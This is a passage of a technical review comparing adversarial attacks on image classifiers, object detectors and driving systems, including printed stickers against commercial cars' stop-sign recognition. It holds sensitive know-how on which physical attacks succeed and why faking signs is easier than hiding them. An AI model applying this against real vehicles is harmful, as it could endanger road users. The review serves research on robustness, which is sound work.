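Gu and colleagues also limited changes to about 8/255, but still found the transformer weaker. Altering one tile fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. The choice of tile probably explains part of the disagreement. Fu and colleagues searched for a sensitive tile, which helps more against convolutional networks because their vulnerability varies more with position. In their unrestricted attack, choosing the tile by its gradients instead of at random lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 20.4% to 12.7%, while the best choice for DeiT-tiny lowered it only from 5.2% to 4.0%. Lovisotto and colleagues likewise caution that a patch in the centre might have hurt their ResNet more than one in the corner.

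A patch's alignment with the tile grid also matters. Gu and colleagues' patches for DeiT-small almost never worked after a shift of one pixel, but still worked in about 8% of cases after a shift of exactly one tile. However, a patch can work without exact alignment if it is made for its position. When Gu and colleagues made a patch for a random position that could straddle several tiles, it fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, compared with 61.5% for an aligned patch. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) therefore goes too far in describing exact alignment as a requirement of these early patches.

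In an earlier comparison, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained the two designs under matched conditions and found no clear difference between them. The comparison included attacks with textured patches, according to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). These patches do not specifically target a transformer's tiles or attention, so transformers could still have a weakness that appears only under attacks made for them.

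Recent tests have not settled the matter. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches fooled the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny in only 0.71% and 0.67% of cases, and fooled the convolutional networks more often. But *STRAP-ViT* (2026) reports that its defence raised ViT-B/16's accuracy under an attack of Brown and colleagues' type by 75 percentage points to 77.9%, so accuracy without the defence was only about 3%. A gap this large on the same architecture must come mainly from differences in the attacks or the test conditions. A comparison of current models would need to match their training and use the strongest available attack on each, and no published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done both.

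## How do these attacks compare with attacks on the whole image?

Dense attacks, which change the whole image, and attacks on about 30 scattered pixels both fool normally trained networks on more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Changing one pixel was enough for 23% to 35% of images in the original tests. Training a network to resist faint changes across the whole image may not protect it from attacks on a few pixels, since such a network can still fail on more than 90% of images when an attacker recolours 20 pixels.

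### Two meanings of "unconstrained"

An "unconstrained" attack on the whole image could mean two things. Under the first meaning, the attacker has no limit at all and can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a toaster. The network then correctly classifies the image as a toaster, so a success rate of 100% would not reveal any weakness in the network.

A dense attack can change any pixel, but only slightly. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest value. Su and colleagues describe their k-pixel attack as the opposite. Both limits are meant to keep the picture recognisable, the first by keeping every change faint and the second by leaving most pixels unchanged.

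### Which attacks include which

Every patch of at most k pixels is also a k-pixel change, so a network's true robust accuracy against k-pixel attacks can't be higher than its robust accuracy against patches of that size.

Dense and k-pixel attacks allow some of the same changes, but not all. A k-pixel attack can turn a black pixel white, but a dense attack with a limit of 8/255 cannot, because this changes each of the pixel's values by 255 steps, about 32 times the 8 steps allowed. A dense attack can alter all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, while a k-pixel attack can alter only k of them. Both can make small changes to a few pixels, such as shifting one pixel's values by 8/255.

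Results for patch attacks can also be used to check results for scattered-pixel attacks. Zhong and Liu trained a network against scattered-pixel attacks on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. Its robust accuracy was 61.2% under sparse-AutoAttack, their combination of three attacks, when 200 scattered pixels could change, but only 10.0% with two 10×10 patches. Two such patches change at most 200 pixels, so the scattered-pixel attack could have made the same changes. Both results seem to describe the same network, since the accuracy without an attack is 86.2% in each case. If so, the network's true robust accuracy against 200 changed pixels is at most 10.0%, and the search for scattered pixels missed most of the changes that work.

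The same comparison on CIFAR-10 lowers the reported accuracy under a 20-pixel attack from 61.7% to at most 46.7%, the accuracy under an attack with two 3×3 patches. The normally trained networks show no such conflict, because the scattered-pixel attack succeeded on every image.

### Equal length, unequal effect

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which gives these L2 lengths:

- one pixel, each value changed by 1: √3 ≈ 1.73
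- every value changed by 8/255: √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

By this measure, the two changes are almost the same size. In general, k fully changed pixels have the same L2 length as a change of ε to every value of an N-pixel image when

k = N·ε²

For a 224×224 photograph and ε = 8/255, k is about 49, close to the 50 pixels that many ImageNet tests allow. The table shows the largest possible size of each change. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.

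| Change | Pixels | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, every value by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| 224×224, 50 pixels | 50 | 150 | 12.2 | 1 |
| 224×224, one 20×20 patch | 400 | 1,200 | 34.6 | 1 |
| 224×224, every value by 8/255 | 50,176 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

Real pixel changes are usually smaller than these maximums, since a value that starts at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5.

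Changes of equal length can have very different effects. Take a linear model, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose all its weights have the same size w, and the attacker moves every value in the direction that lowers the margin:

- dense change: 3,072 × 8/255 × w ≈ 96.4w
- one-pixel change: 3 × 1 × w = 3w

The dense change moves the score about 32 times as far. In this model, changing one pixel works only if the margin is below 3w. Whenever the margin is that small, changing every value by 1/1,024 would also work. That is a quarter of one colour step, too small for an ordinary image file to store.

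If real networks behaved like this, 23% to 35% of the images they classify correctly would be within a quarter of a colour step of a wrong answer. It is much more plausible that the model's assumptions fail. Sensitivity can be uneven. In a linear model, one pixel can match the whole dense change if it is about 32 times as sensitive as the average pixel. The network can also respond non-linearly, so that the effect of a large change to one pixel can't be predicted from the effects of small changes.

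Earlier tests support both explanations. One-pixel changes that succeeded rarely worked when moved to a random position in the same image, which suggests that some positions are more sensitive than others. The gradient also poorly predicted the effect of a full pixel change, as it would in a non-linear network.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the fast gradient sign method, explained adversarial examples as the result of many small changes adding up. Su and colleagues argue that this explanation may be unnecessary, because changing one pixel was enough to fool the model on many images. However, their attack makes a large change to that pixel's three color values, so it does not test what thousands of small changes do. Accumulation can still explain attacks on the whole image, but one-pixel attacks need a different explanation.

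### One pixel, thirty pixels and all of them

Su and colleagues compared their results on the original CIFAR-10 images with those of two earlier methods, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's search for a small set of pixels and the fast gradient sign method. "Confidence" is the average probability that the network assigned to the wrong label when an attack succeeded.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Network in Network: success | Confidence | VGG16: success | Confidence |
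|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 35.2% | 60% | 31.4% | 54% |
| Search for a few pixels | 30 to 33 | 97.9% | 72% | 98.0% | 77% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1,024 | 93.7% | 93% | 90.9% | 90% |

In this table, one pixel was enough for about a third of the natural images, not "most" of them as the caption claims. The table also leaves out AllConv, the hardest to fool of the three networks tested.

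Changing about 30 pixels worked more often than changing all of them, but this does not show that attacks on a few pixels are stronger in general. The fast gradient sign method changes the whole image in a single step, and Zhong and Liu note that whole-image attacks with many steps perform much better. The table also omits the limit on how much each colour value could change, which strongly affects the success rate of whole-image attacks. Su and colleagues credit the other two methods' figures to earlier papers, so the networks may have differed too.

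In the equal-weight model, fully changing about 32 pixels would move the score as far as a dense change, one that alters every pixel, of 8/255. The 30 to 33 pixels in the table fit this well, but the match may be chance because the limit on the dense change is unknown.

### The cost of keeping pixels together

In random-search tests by Croce and colleagues, attacks that changed 50 scattered pixels succeeded 97.6% of the time on VGG and 94.6% on ResNet, compared with 87.8% and 79.5% for attacks using a 20×20 patch. The patch attacks failed about four to five times as often, although they changed eight times as many pixels.

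The cost is smaller for an attacker who has the network's gradients. Zhong and Liu compared shapes with similar numbers of pixels on a normally trained ImageNet-100 network. The table shows the robust accuracy under random search alone and under sparse-AutoAttack, which adds two gradient attacks:

| Pixels that may change | Random search | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scattered pixels | 0.2% | 0.0% |
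| Two 10×10 patches (200 pixels) | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| One full row (224 pixels) | 54.8% | 5.2% |

Changing adjacent pixels therefore seems less effective in large part because the right colours are hard to find without gradients. Successful rows and patches exist for nearly all of these photographs, but random search often fails to find them.

Zhong and Liu also combined the two kinds of limit. They confined the change to a small shape and limited how much each value could move, which produces something like a faint watermark. The same network had an accuracy of 83.0% before the attack, and sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to these levels:

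| Largest change per value | Circle (208 pixels) | Letter "A" (1,747 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 16/255 | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| 32/255 | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 64/255 | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The letter covers about 3.5% of the image, so an attacker on this network needs neither strong colours nor access to the whole picture. The circle at 64/255 and the letter at 8/255 make almost the same total change (L1 sizes of about 157 and 164). Under the equal-weight model, their effects would be nearly equal, but the circle failed on more than four times as many images. Spreading the change over more pixels apparently helped, although the letter also reaches across a larger part of the picture.

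### Does robustness carry over?

In adversarial training, a network learns from images that an attack has altered. Zhong and Liu attacked ten public CIFAR-10 networks by changing 20 pixels. The networks had been trained this way against attacks with an L∞, L2 or L1 limit. SparseFool, one of the older attacks they tried, is included for comparison.

| Training | Networks | Accuracy, no attack | Under SparseFool | Under sparse-AutoAttack |
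|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 93.9% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ attacks (limit 8/255) | 4 | 84.6% to 92.4% | 49.4% to 54.5% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| Against L2 attacks (limit 0.5) | 4 | 89.8% to 95.2% | 55.0% to 64.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| Against L1 attacks (limit 12) | 2 | 76.2% to 80.7% | 60.8% to 65.4% | 16.8% to 16.9% |

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, lists the four L∞-trained networks at roughly 55% to 68% robust accuracy against dense attacks of up to 8/255. The networks lose almost all of that protection when an attacker can change 20 pixels to any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports similar results for the same four networks and a fifth, a vision transformer called XCiT. The five networks' robust accuracy was 5.2% to 8.9% under sparse-AutoAttack and 3.1% to 8.5% under GRS, the paper's own attack.

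The training limits help explain the pattern. L∞ training covers changes of up to 8/255 per value, and a full change is about 32 times larger. An L2 limit of 0.5 is too small for even one fully changed pixel, which can have an L2 length of 1.73. An L1 limit of 12 allows four such pixels, so L1 training includes changes that resemble a sparse attack. Zhong and Liu's related explanation for the L1-trained networks' better results is that L1 is the closest convex substitute for counting pixels.

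Testing with SparseFool alone could have led to the opposite conclusion, that robustness to dense attacks carries over well to sparse ones. Under SparseFool, the L∞-trained networks still classified about half of the images correctly, close to their scores against dense attacks.

The benefit of L∞ training is no clearer on ImageNet. When sparse-AutoAttack could change 50 pixels, a normally trained ResNet-50 had 2.6% robust accuracy, and three L∞-trained convolutional networks had 4.2% to 7.6%. With 20 pixels, the normally trained network had 17.6% and the other three had 11.4% to 19.1%. Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered photographs, which lowers their robust accuracy and may hide some benefit of the training. An L∞-trained XCiT did much better, with 28.4% at 50 pixels. The comparison included no normally trained XCiT, so the higher accuracy could come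 from the architecture instead of the training.

Neither paper's main comparison includes the reverse test, a dense attack on networks trained only against sparse ones. Such a network would probably fail often because its training included no images with every pixel changed, but this needs to be measured.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) offer some evidence that adversarial training can help against sparse attacks. They trained nine kinds of network against attacks with limits ranging from L1 to L2. They then adjusted the strength of each attack until the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, and counted the changed pixels. After adversarial training, attacks with limits near L1 generally had to change a larger share of the image.

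Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works particularly well against sparse attacks, but their attacks had no fixed limit on the number of pixels. Even if an L1 attack changes most of an image, an attack on 20 pixels could still succeed. Their training also included L1 attacks, so the result is consistent with Zhong and Liu's results for L1-trained networks and does not show that L∞ training helps.

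### Both attacks on the same driving planners

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tests dense (whole-image) and patch attacks on four driving planners. Each planner turns camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above, scores a fixed set of possible paths and chooses the highest-scoring one, with no separate safety check afterwards. The attacks use the planner's gradients to make it favour paths that rush forward, drift sideways or brake suddenly.

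The dense attack changed each value of the front-camera image by at most 8/255, with a new perturbation for every frame. For the patch attack, the researchers made one patch for all scenes and pasted it digitally onto vehicles in recorded drives. It covered half of the box around the chosen vehicle. They call this a physical attack, but no camera photographed the patch. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the planner's fault:

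| Planner | Dense test: no attack | Dense attack | Patch test: no attack | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The dense attack caused far more collisions on every planner, but its task was easier because it could be tailored to each frame, whereas the patch had to work in every scene. The collision rates without an attack also differ between the two tests, most of all for GTRS-Dense, so the scenes were evidently not the same. A fairer comparison would use a universal dense perturbation or a patch made for each frame.

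The dense attack also made the planners leave the road in 10% to 60% of scenes, compared with about 1% to 2% for the patch. The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but that figure is one of these off-road rates.

The attack's goal mattered as much as the kind of change it made to the image. A standard dense attack with the same limit, which aimed only to increase the planner's training error, produced collision rates of 9.1% on DiffusionDrive and 8.0% on GTRS-Dense. The DiffusionDrive rate is lower than the 13.6% for the optimised patch, and the GTRS-Dense rate is almost the same as without an attack. In a smaller test on GTRS-Aug, raising the dense limit from 16/255 to 32/255 did not change the collision rate.

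Collision rates are also more informative here than the paper's attack success rates. Random patches hardly affected collisions, yet their attack success rates were 42% to 55%, compared with 51% to 69% for the optimised patches.

Unlike a patch attack, a dense attack on a real vehicle would require intercepting the camera's data and changing it before the planner receives it. Bouzidi and colleagues needed one to two seconds to calculate each dense perturbation on a consumer graphics card, which is too slow for a live video feed. The patch took longer to make, but an attacker would need to make it only once.

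### Practical differences

The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how visible an attack is. Zhong and Liu acknowledge that a few strongly recoloured pixels remain visible. Duhme and colleagues prefer measures that give little weight to tiny changes, even when those changes affect many pixels. Visibility matters only if a person looks at the image or the scene.

Attackers can reuse whole-image perturbations as well as patches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that one dense perturbation could fool a network on many images.

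Hiding the model's weights offers limited protection against any of these attacks. Croce and colleagues illustrate this for sparse attacks with a linear model. Measuring every weight for a 224×224 colour image would take about 150,000 queries, one for each colour value. A random search needs far fewer if the attack only requires a good set of values, not the best one. According to their formula, finding 150 values among the 10,000 most useful takes fewer than 16,100 queries on average.

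The table compares the three kinds of attack. Its query counts and transfer rates come from separate experiments, so they indicate only rough differences.

| | Dense attack | k-pixel attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Usually hard to see at 8/255 | Isolated dots, often visible up close | Plainly visible |
| Knowledge needed | Gradients or model outputs | Model outputs are often enough | Gradients or model outputs; gradients help greatly in targeted attacks |
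| Cost for one image | One gradient for the simplest white-box attack | Median of 88 to 150 queries with 50 pixels on ImageNet | Median of 429 to 438 queries with a 20×20 patch on ImageNet |
| Reuse across images | Possible with a universal perturbation | Usually made for one image | Possible, but needs a larger patch |
| Transfer to other models | Possible; depends on the attack and the models | 28% to 57% with 20 pixels between two CIFAR-10 networks, any wrong label | Chosen label in at most about 11% of cases on ordinary ImageNet networks |
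| Physical use | Difficult; some printed images still work | Difficult to place exact pixels in a scene | Practical as a sticker or printed object |

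## Do patches work against object detectors and in front of a camera?

Patches work well against object detectors when the attacker pastes them into image files, but much less reliably in front of a camera. In digital tests, one small patch in the corner of a picture can make a detector miss almost every object. When researchers tested printed stickers against four commercial car models, the stickers hid a traffic sign in only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

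### What a detector outputs

Unlike a classifier, an object detector lists the objects in an image, each with a box, a label and a confidence score. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) describes how YOLOv2, a widely used detector, does this. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid, and each cell proposes five boxes. Each proposal has a position, a size, a probability for every class and an "objectness" score, which indicates how likely the box is to contain an object. The detector discards proposals with low objectness and then removes duplicates. Faster R-CNN, another common detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels them.

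A patch can cause two kinds of failure:

- A false object: the detector reports something that isn't there, such as a stop sign on a blank wall.
- A missed object: the detector leaves out something that is there. If the objectness threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian scores 0.8, the attacker only has to lower the score by a little more than 0.3. No particular wrong label is necessary.

Researchers usually measure detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0% to 100%. A detector scores high if it finds most objects, draws its boxes in the right places and raises few false alarms. mAP covers a range of confidence thresholds and averages the results over all classes.

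### Early attacks on detectors

Brown and colleagues' toaster patch fools classifiers, but Faster R-CNN still recognised every object in a photograph when Liu, Yang and colleagues pasted the patch into it (*DPATCH*, 2018). They point out that Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 regions in an image, so an attacker has to change far more than one decision. They designed a patch that attacks the boxes and the labels together. In the targeted version, they treat the patch as the only object in the picture and adjust its colours until the detector reports nothing else.

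Liu and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. They pasted the same 40×40-pixel patch into the top left corner of every test image. The table shows the mAP:

| Detector | No patch | Untargeted patch made on this detector | Patch made on the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 75.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| YOLO | 65.7% | 0.0% | 0.02% |

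The 0.0% must be a mistake, because the results for the 20 classes average 3.4%. Detection still collapsed on both detectors, and the patches transferred between detectors far better than the targeted ImageNet patches did between classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested only digital images.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, made a patch that suppressed nearly all of YOLOv3's detections, even of objects far from the patch. They measured the effect on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and then ran the detector on live webcam images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes their method as maximising the detector's training error while randomly varying the patch's rotation, size, position and brightness.

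Thys and colleagues (2019) optimised a patch to hide people from the detector YOLOv2, using pictures of people of different sizes and in different poses. They printed the patch on cardboard and placed it in front of a person's body. YOLOv2's average precision for people fell from 100% to 25.5%, according to a comparison in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026). The 100% baseline suggests that the detector's own detections on unaltered images served as the correct answers. The patch had to cover the torso, and Hoory and colleagues note that Thys's team did not measure the effect of the viewing angle. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) reports that patches made for YOLOv2 also transfer poorly to its successor, YOLOv3.

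### Attacks on newer detectors

Digital attacks still succeed against newer detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a patch made using YOLOv9 lowered that detector's mAP to 6.95% on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs.

PatchBandit, a black-box attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, fits a new patch to each image using only the detector's boxes and confidence scores. At each step, it picks a promising position, tries random colour variations, and moves towards those that lower the detector's confidence in the class it had detected most confidently. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. The attack succeeds only if the confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends no higher than 0.10.

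| Detector | Success | Median patch area | Success with a fixed patch, 14.8% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 71.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 79.6% |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 55.4% |

Starting with a small patch and growing it when necessary therefore worked better than starting with a large one. The lower rate on YOLOS is only weak evidence that transformers resist patches, because PatchBandit does not target attention, unlike Lovisotto and colleagues' patch for the detector DETR.

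These rates are hard to compare with other results because the paper names neither the image collection nor the number of images. PatchBandit also favours positions on or near objects, and without a control using plain patches, it is unclear how often the patch worked simply by covering the object. The figures for Faster R-CNN also conflict, because the paper gives a confidence drop of only 0.075 but a success rate of 89.7%, and every success requires a drop of at least 0.25.

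The number of queries is uncertain too. The paper gives two medians for YOLOv5, 49 and 1,079, and two for Faster R-CNN, 8 and 177. In both cases the larger number is about 22 times the smaller, so the smaller one probably counts search steps of about 22 queries each. If so, PatchBandit needed about 100 times fewer queries than an earlier black-box attack that used 110,000, whereas the paper claims over 1,000 times fewer. The earlier attack also had the harder task of making a universal patch.

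### What changes between the file and the camera

A patch in an image file reaches the detector exactly as the attacker made it. A printed patch does not, for several reasons:

- Printers cannot reproduce every colour that a file can store.
- Distance shrinks the patch. A sticker that is 100 pixels wide at 5 metres is 25 pixels wide at 20 metres and covers one sixteenth as many pixels.
- A flat patch looks narrower from the side. At 60° from the front, it appears half as wide.
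- Sunlight, shadows and reflections change its brightness and contrast.
- Motion, poor focus and resizing mix neighbouring pixels together, which removes fine detail.
- A video shows the patch in many frames, each from a slightly different position. Depending on the system, the attack may have to work in nearly all of them or in just one.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 physical attacks, also names lighting, distance and the camera as factors that limit them.

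A one-pixel attack is unlikely to work after these changes. Suppose a camera records frames 1,920 pixels wide and the software shrinks them to 480 pixels for the model. Each pixel the model receives is the average of 4×4 = 16 camera pixels. Turning one camera pixel from black to white changes the model's pixel by only about 16 of 255 colour steps, far less than the average change in successful one-pixel attacks.

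The attacker could instead put a larger dot in the scene, so that it fills a whole pixel of the model's input. If the camera's view is 60° wide, the dot has to be about 2.4 centimetres across at 10 metres. The same dot fills only a quarter of a pixel at 20 metres and covers four pixels at 5 metres. The dot also has to land on the right pixel, since most successful one-pixel changes fail when shifted by even one pixel.

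A patch can tolerate more distortion than a single pixel. Blur damages its edges and fine detail but leaves its larger shapes, and the attacker can optimise it over many simulated sizes, angles and brightness levels. This comparison is based on geometry, since none of the physical studies described here tested a single pixel in front of a camera.

Zolfi and colleagues avoided the problem of changing viewpoints by putting a translucent sticker on the camera lens, where it stays in the same part of every frame. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that the detector missed 42.3% of stop signs in a physical test. However, this attack requires access to the camera.

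Hoory and colleagues attached flat screens to a car and displayed a different patch for each camera position. YOLOv2 failed to detect the car in up to 90% of video frames. The same patches worked on a different car model in up to 71% of frames. The researchers switched the patches by hand, so a real attacker would need a way to track the camera.

Small demonstrations can make a printed patch look more reliable than it is. MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed a PatchBandit patch for a bottle and photographed it in four conditions. YOLOv5 labelled the bottle a chair and a television in the photographs taken from the front and at a 10° tilt. It labelled two other bottles correctly, once with a confidence of 0.81, but put the bounding boxes in the wrong place.

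Such tests are also hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises many physical evaluations for relying on examples alone, or on success rates over video frames that do not allow patches to be compared fairly. Perfectly matched frames with and without a patch are also hard to obtain from the air, so *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares detection scores across separate sets of frames.

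### Stop signs under realistic conditions

Stickers on stop signs became a standard test of physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues first developed the method for sign classifiers and extended it to the YOLOv2 detector in 2018. They attached printed stickers to a stop sign and reported a 63.5% success rate at hiding it from YOLOv2. The rate was 18.9% when they tested the attack on another detector. Hoory and colleagues note that the stickers were not designed for strong changes in lighting, shadows or camera noise.

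Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a larger test, *REAP*, from real street photographs, with 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 images. They worked out each sign's angle from its outline and the lighting from its colours, so that software can draw a patch on the sign as a camera would have recorded it. To choose and check their method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

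They made one patch for each type of sign, using the detector's gradients. An attack succeeded if the detector missed a sign it had previously found or gave it a wrong label. For comparison, they ran the usual kind of digital test, in which they pasted a drawing of a sign with a patch onto different backgrounds. The table shows the success rates for signs grouped into 11 shapes and sizes:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, drawn signs | Real signs | YOLOF, drawn signs | Real signs | DINO, drawn signs | Real signs |
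|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (25 cm square) | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium (twice the area) | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Large (four times the area) | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The small patch was about half as effective on real signs as on drawn ones. Lighting explains a good part of the difference. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The simpler test also lets the attacker make and test the patch on the same drawing, whereas real signs of one type differ from one another.

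The large patch still succeeded more than 80% of the time. It is about the same size as the stickers in Eykholt and colleagues' attack, which helps explain that attack's high success rate. Hingun and colleagues argue that a patch this large would be conspicuous. That matters only if a person is watching the sign.

In a version of the test with 100 types of sign, the attacker had only five photographs of each type to make a patch. The small patch raised the share of missed signs from 4.3% to 15.4% on Faster R-CNN, from 18.5% to 33.7% on YOLOF and from 14.1% to 32.0% on DINO. An attacker with more photographs might do better.

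### Stickers against commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks fool the sign recognition in four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they made patches against two public detectors with each of three published methods, including Eykholt and colleagues', and relied on the patches also working on the cars.

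Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five car-sign pairs and 30 combinations in all. Wang's team tested each combination three times, driving towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Without a patch, the cars displayed the right sign every time.

The attack failed all three times in 28 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method, although its reported transfer rate was the lowest of the three.

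To look for a reason, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. These cars evidently store a sign and its location until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To fake one, it has to work only once. If f₁ to fₘ are the success rates at m such moments, then

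hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% success rate at each of five moments, the attacker hides a sign 3.1% of the time and fakes one 96.9% of the time.

Wang's team applied this model to attacks on the public detectors they were made for. Eykholt and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 56.8% over distances up to 30 metres. The rate was 100% at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% at 5 to 10 metres, so a car would usually detect the sign as it came closer. Taking the memory into account lowered the estimated success rate to 6.6%. For one of the other methods, it fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. An attack from the same paper that creates fake signs had an estimated success rate of 87.6%, and 64.2% on detectors it had not been made for.

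The formulas treat the moments as independent, but a patch that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so the true chance of hiding a sign is probably higher than the estimate. Memory also cannot explain all the failures on the road. One of the two cars that recognise stop signs did not keep them in memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, probably because the patches did not transfer to its detector.

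The slow speed may also have helped the cars. Suppose a car can detect a sign for the last 30 metres, needs one second to memorise it, and an attack has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each second. At 5 mph, the car has about 13 seconds, and the attack hides the sign for the whole approach about 5% of the time. At 30 mph, the car has just over two seconds, and the attack succeeds about 61% of the time. A patch that failed in the car park could therefore succeed at normal speed, if it works on the detector at all.

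Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

### One patch seen from many positions

A patch can also work from one camera position and fail from another. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured this by reconstructing real scenes in 3D from ordinary photographs. They made a patch for one view of an object, fixed it to the object's surface in the reconstruction, and rendered the scene from other positions without changing the patch.

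To check the method, the researchers attached printed patches to seven real objects, including three traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each. Each patch covered about 20% of the object and was designed to make a vision transformer that classifies images predict a chosen wrong label. They had used the same model to make the patches. They compared the photographs with their reconstructions and with images made by a common shortcut, which stretches a flat picture of the patch and pastes it onto the scene.

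| Distance | Viewing angle | Success in photographs | Flat overlay | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
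| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The average success rate fell only slightly, from 51.7% with the overlay to 45.3% in photographs. The overlay's large error was in close views from the side, where it predicted success in about 60% of cases but the real patch almost never worked. At 1 to 3 metres and similarly wide angles, the real patch worked in two thirds of cases, so a wide angle alone does not defeat a patch. The difference may come from the particular objects and positions in each group.

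Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between their method and the photographs, but this figure compares only the overall averages, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overstated success by 15 to 17 percentage points. They therefore base their conclusions on shorter distances, which limits what the method can show about road signs.

They then applied it to 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. The attack succeeded most often near the view for which they had made the patch, and less often as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, where they tried to hide signs from two detectors, the effect also depended on the direction of movement, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side. Larger patches worked better but still failed at some distances and angles.

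### How practical is the threat?

Successes on real products support the view that physical patches are a practical threat. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two attacks hid a stop sign from one car on every run. Even if an attack's average success rate across several car models is low, owners of a vulnerable model are still at risk, and an attacker can try several patches and keep the one that works.

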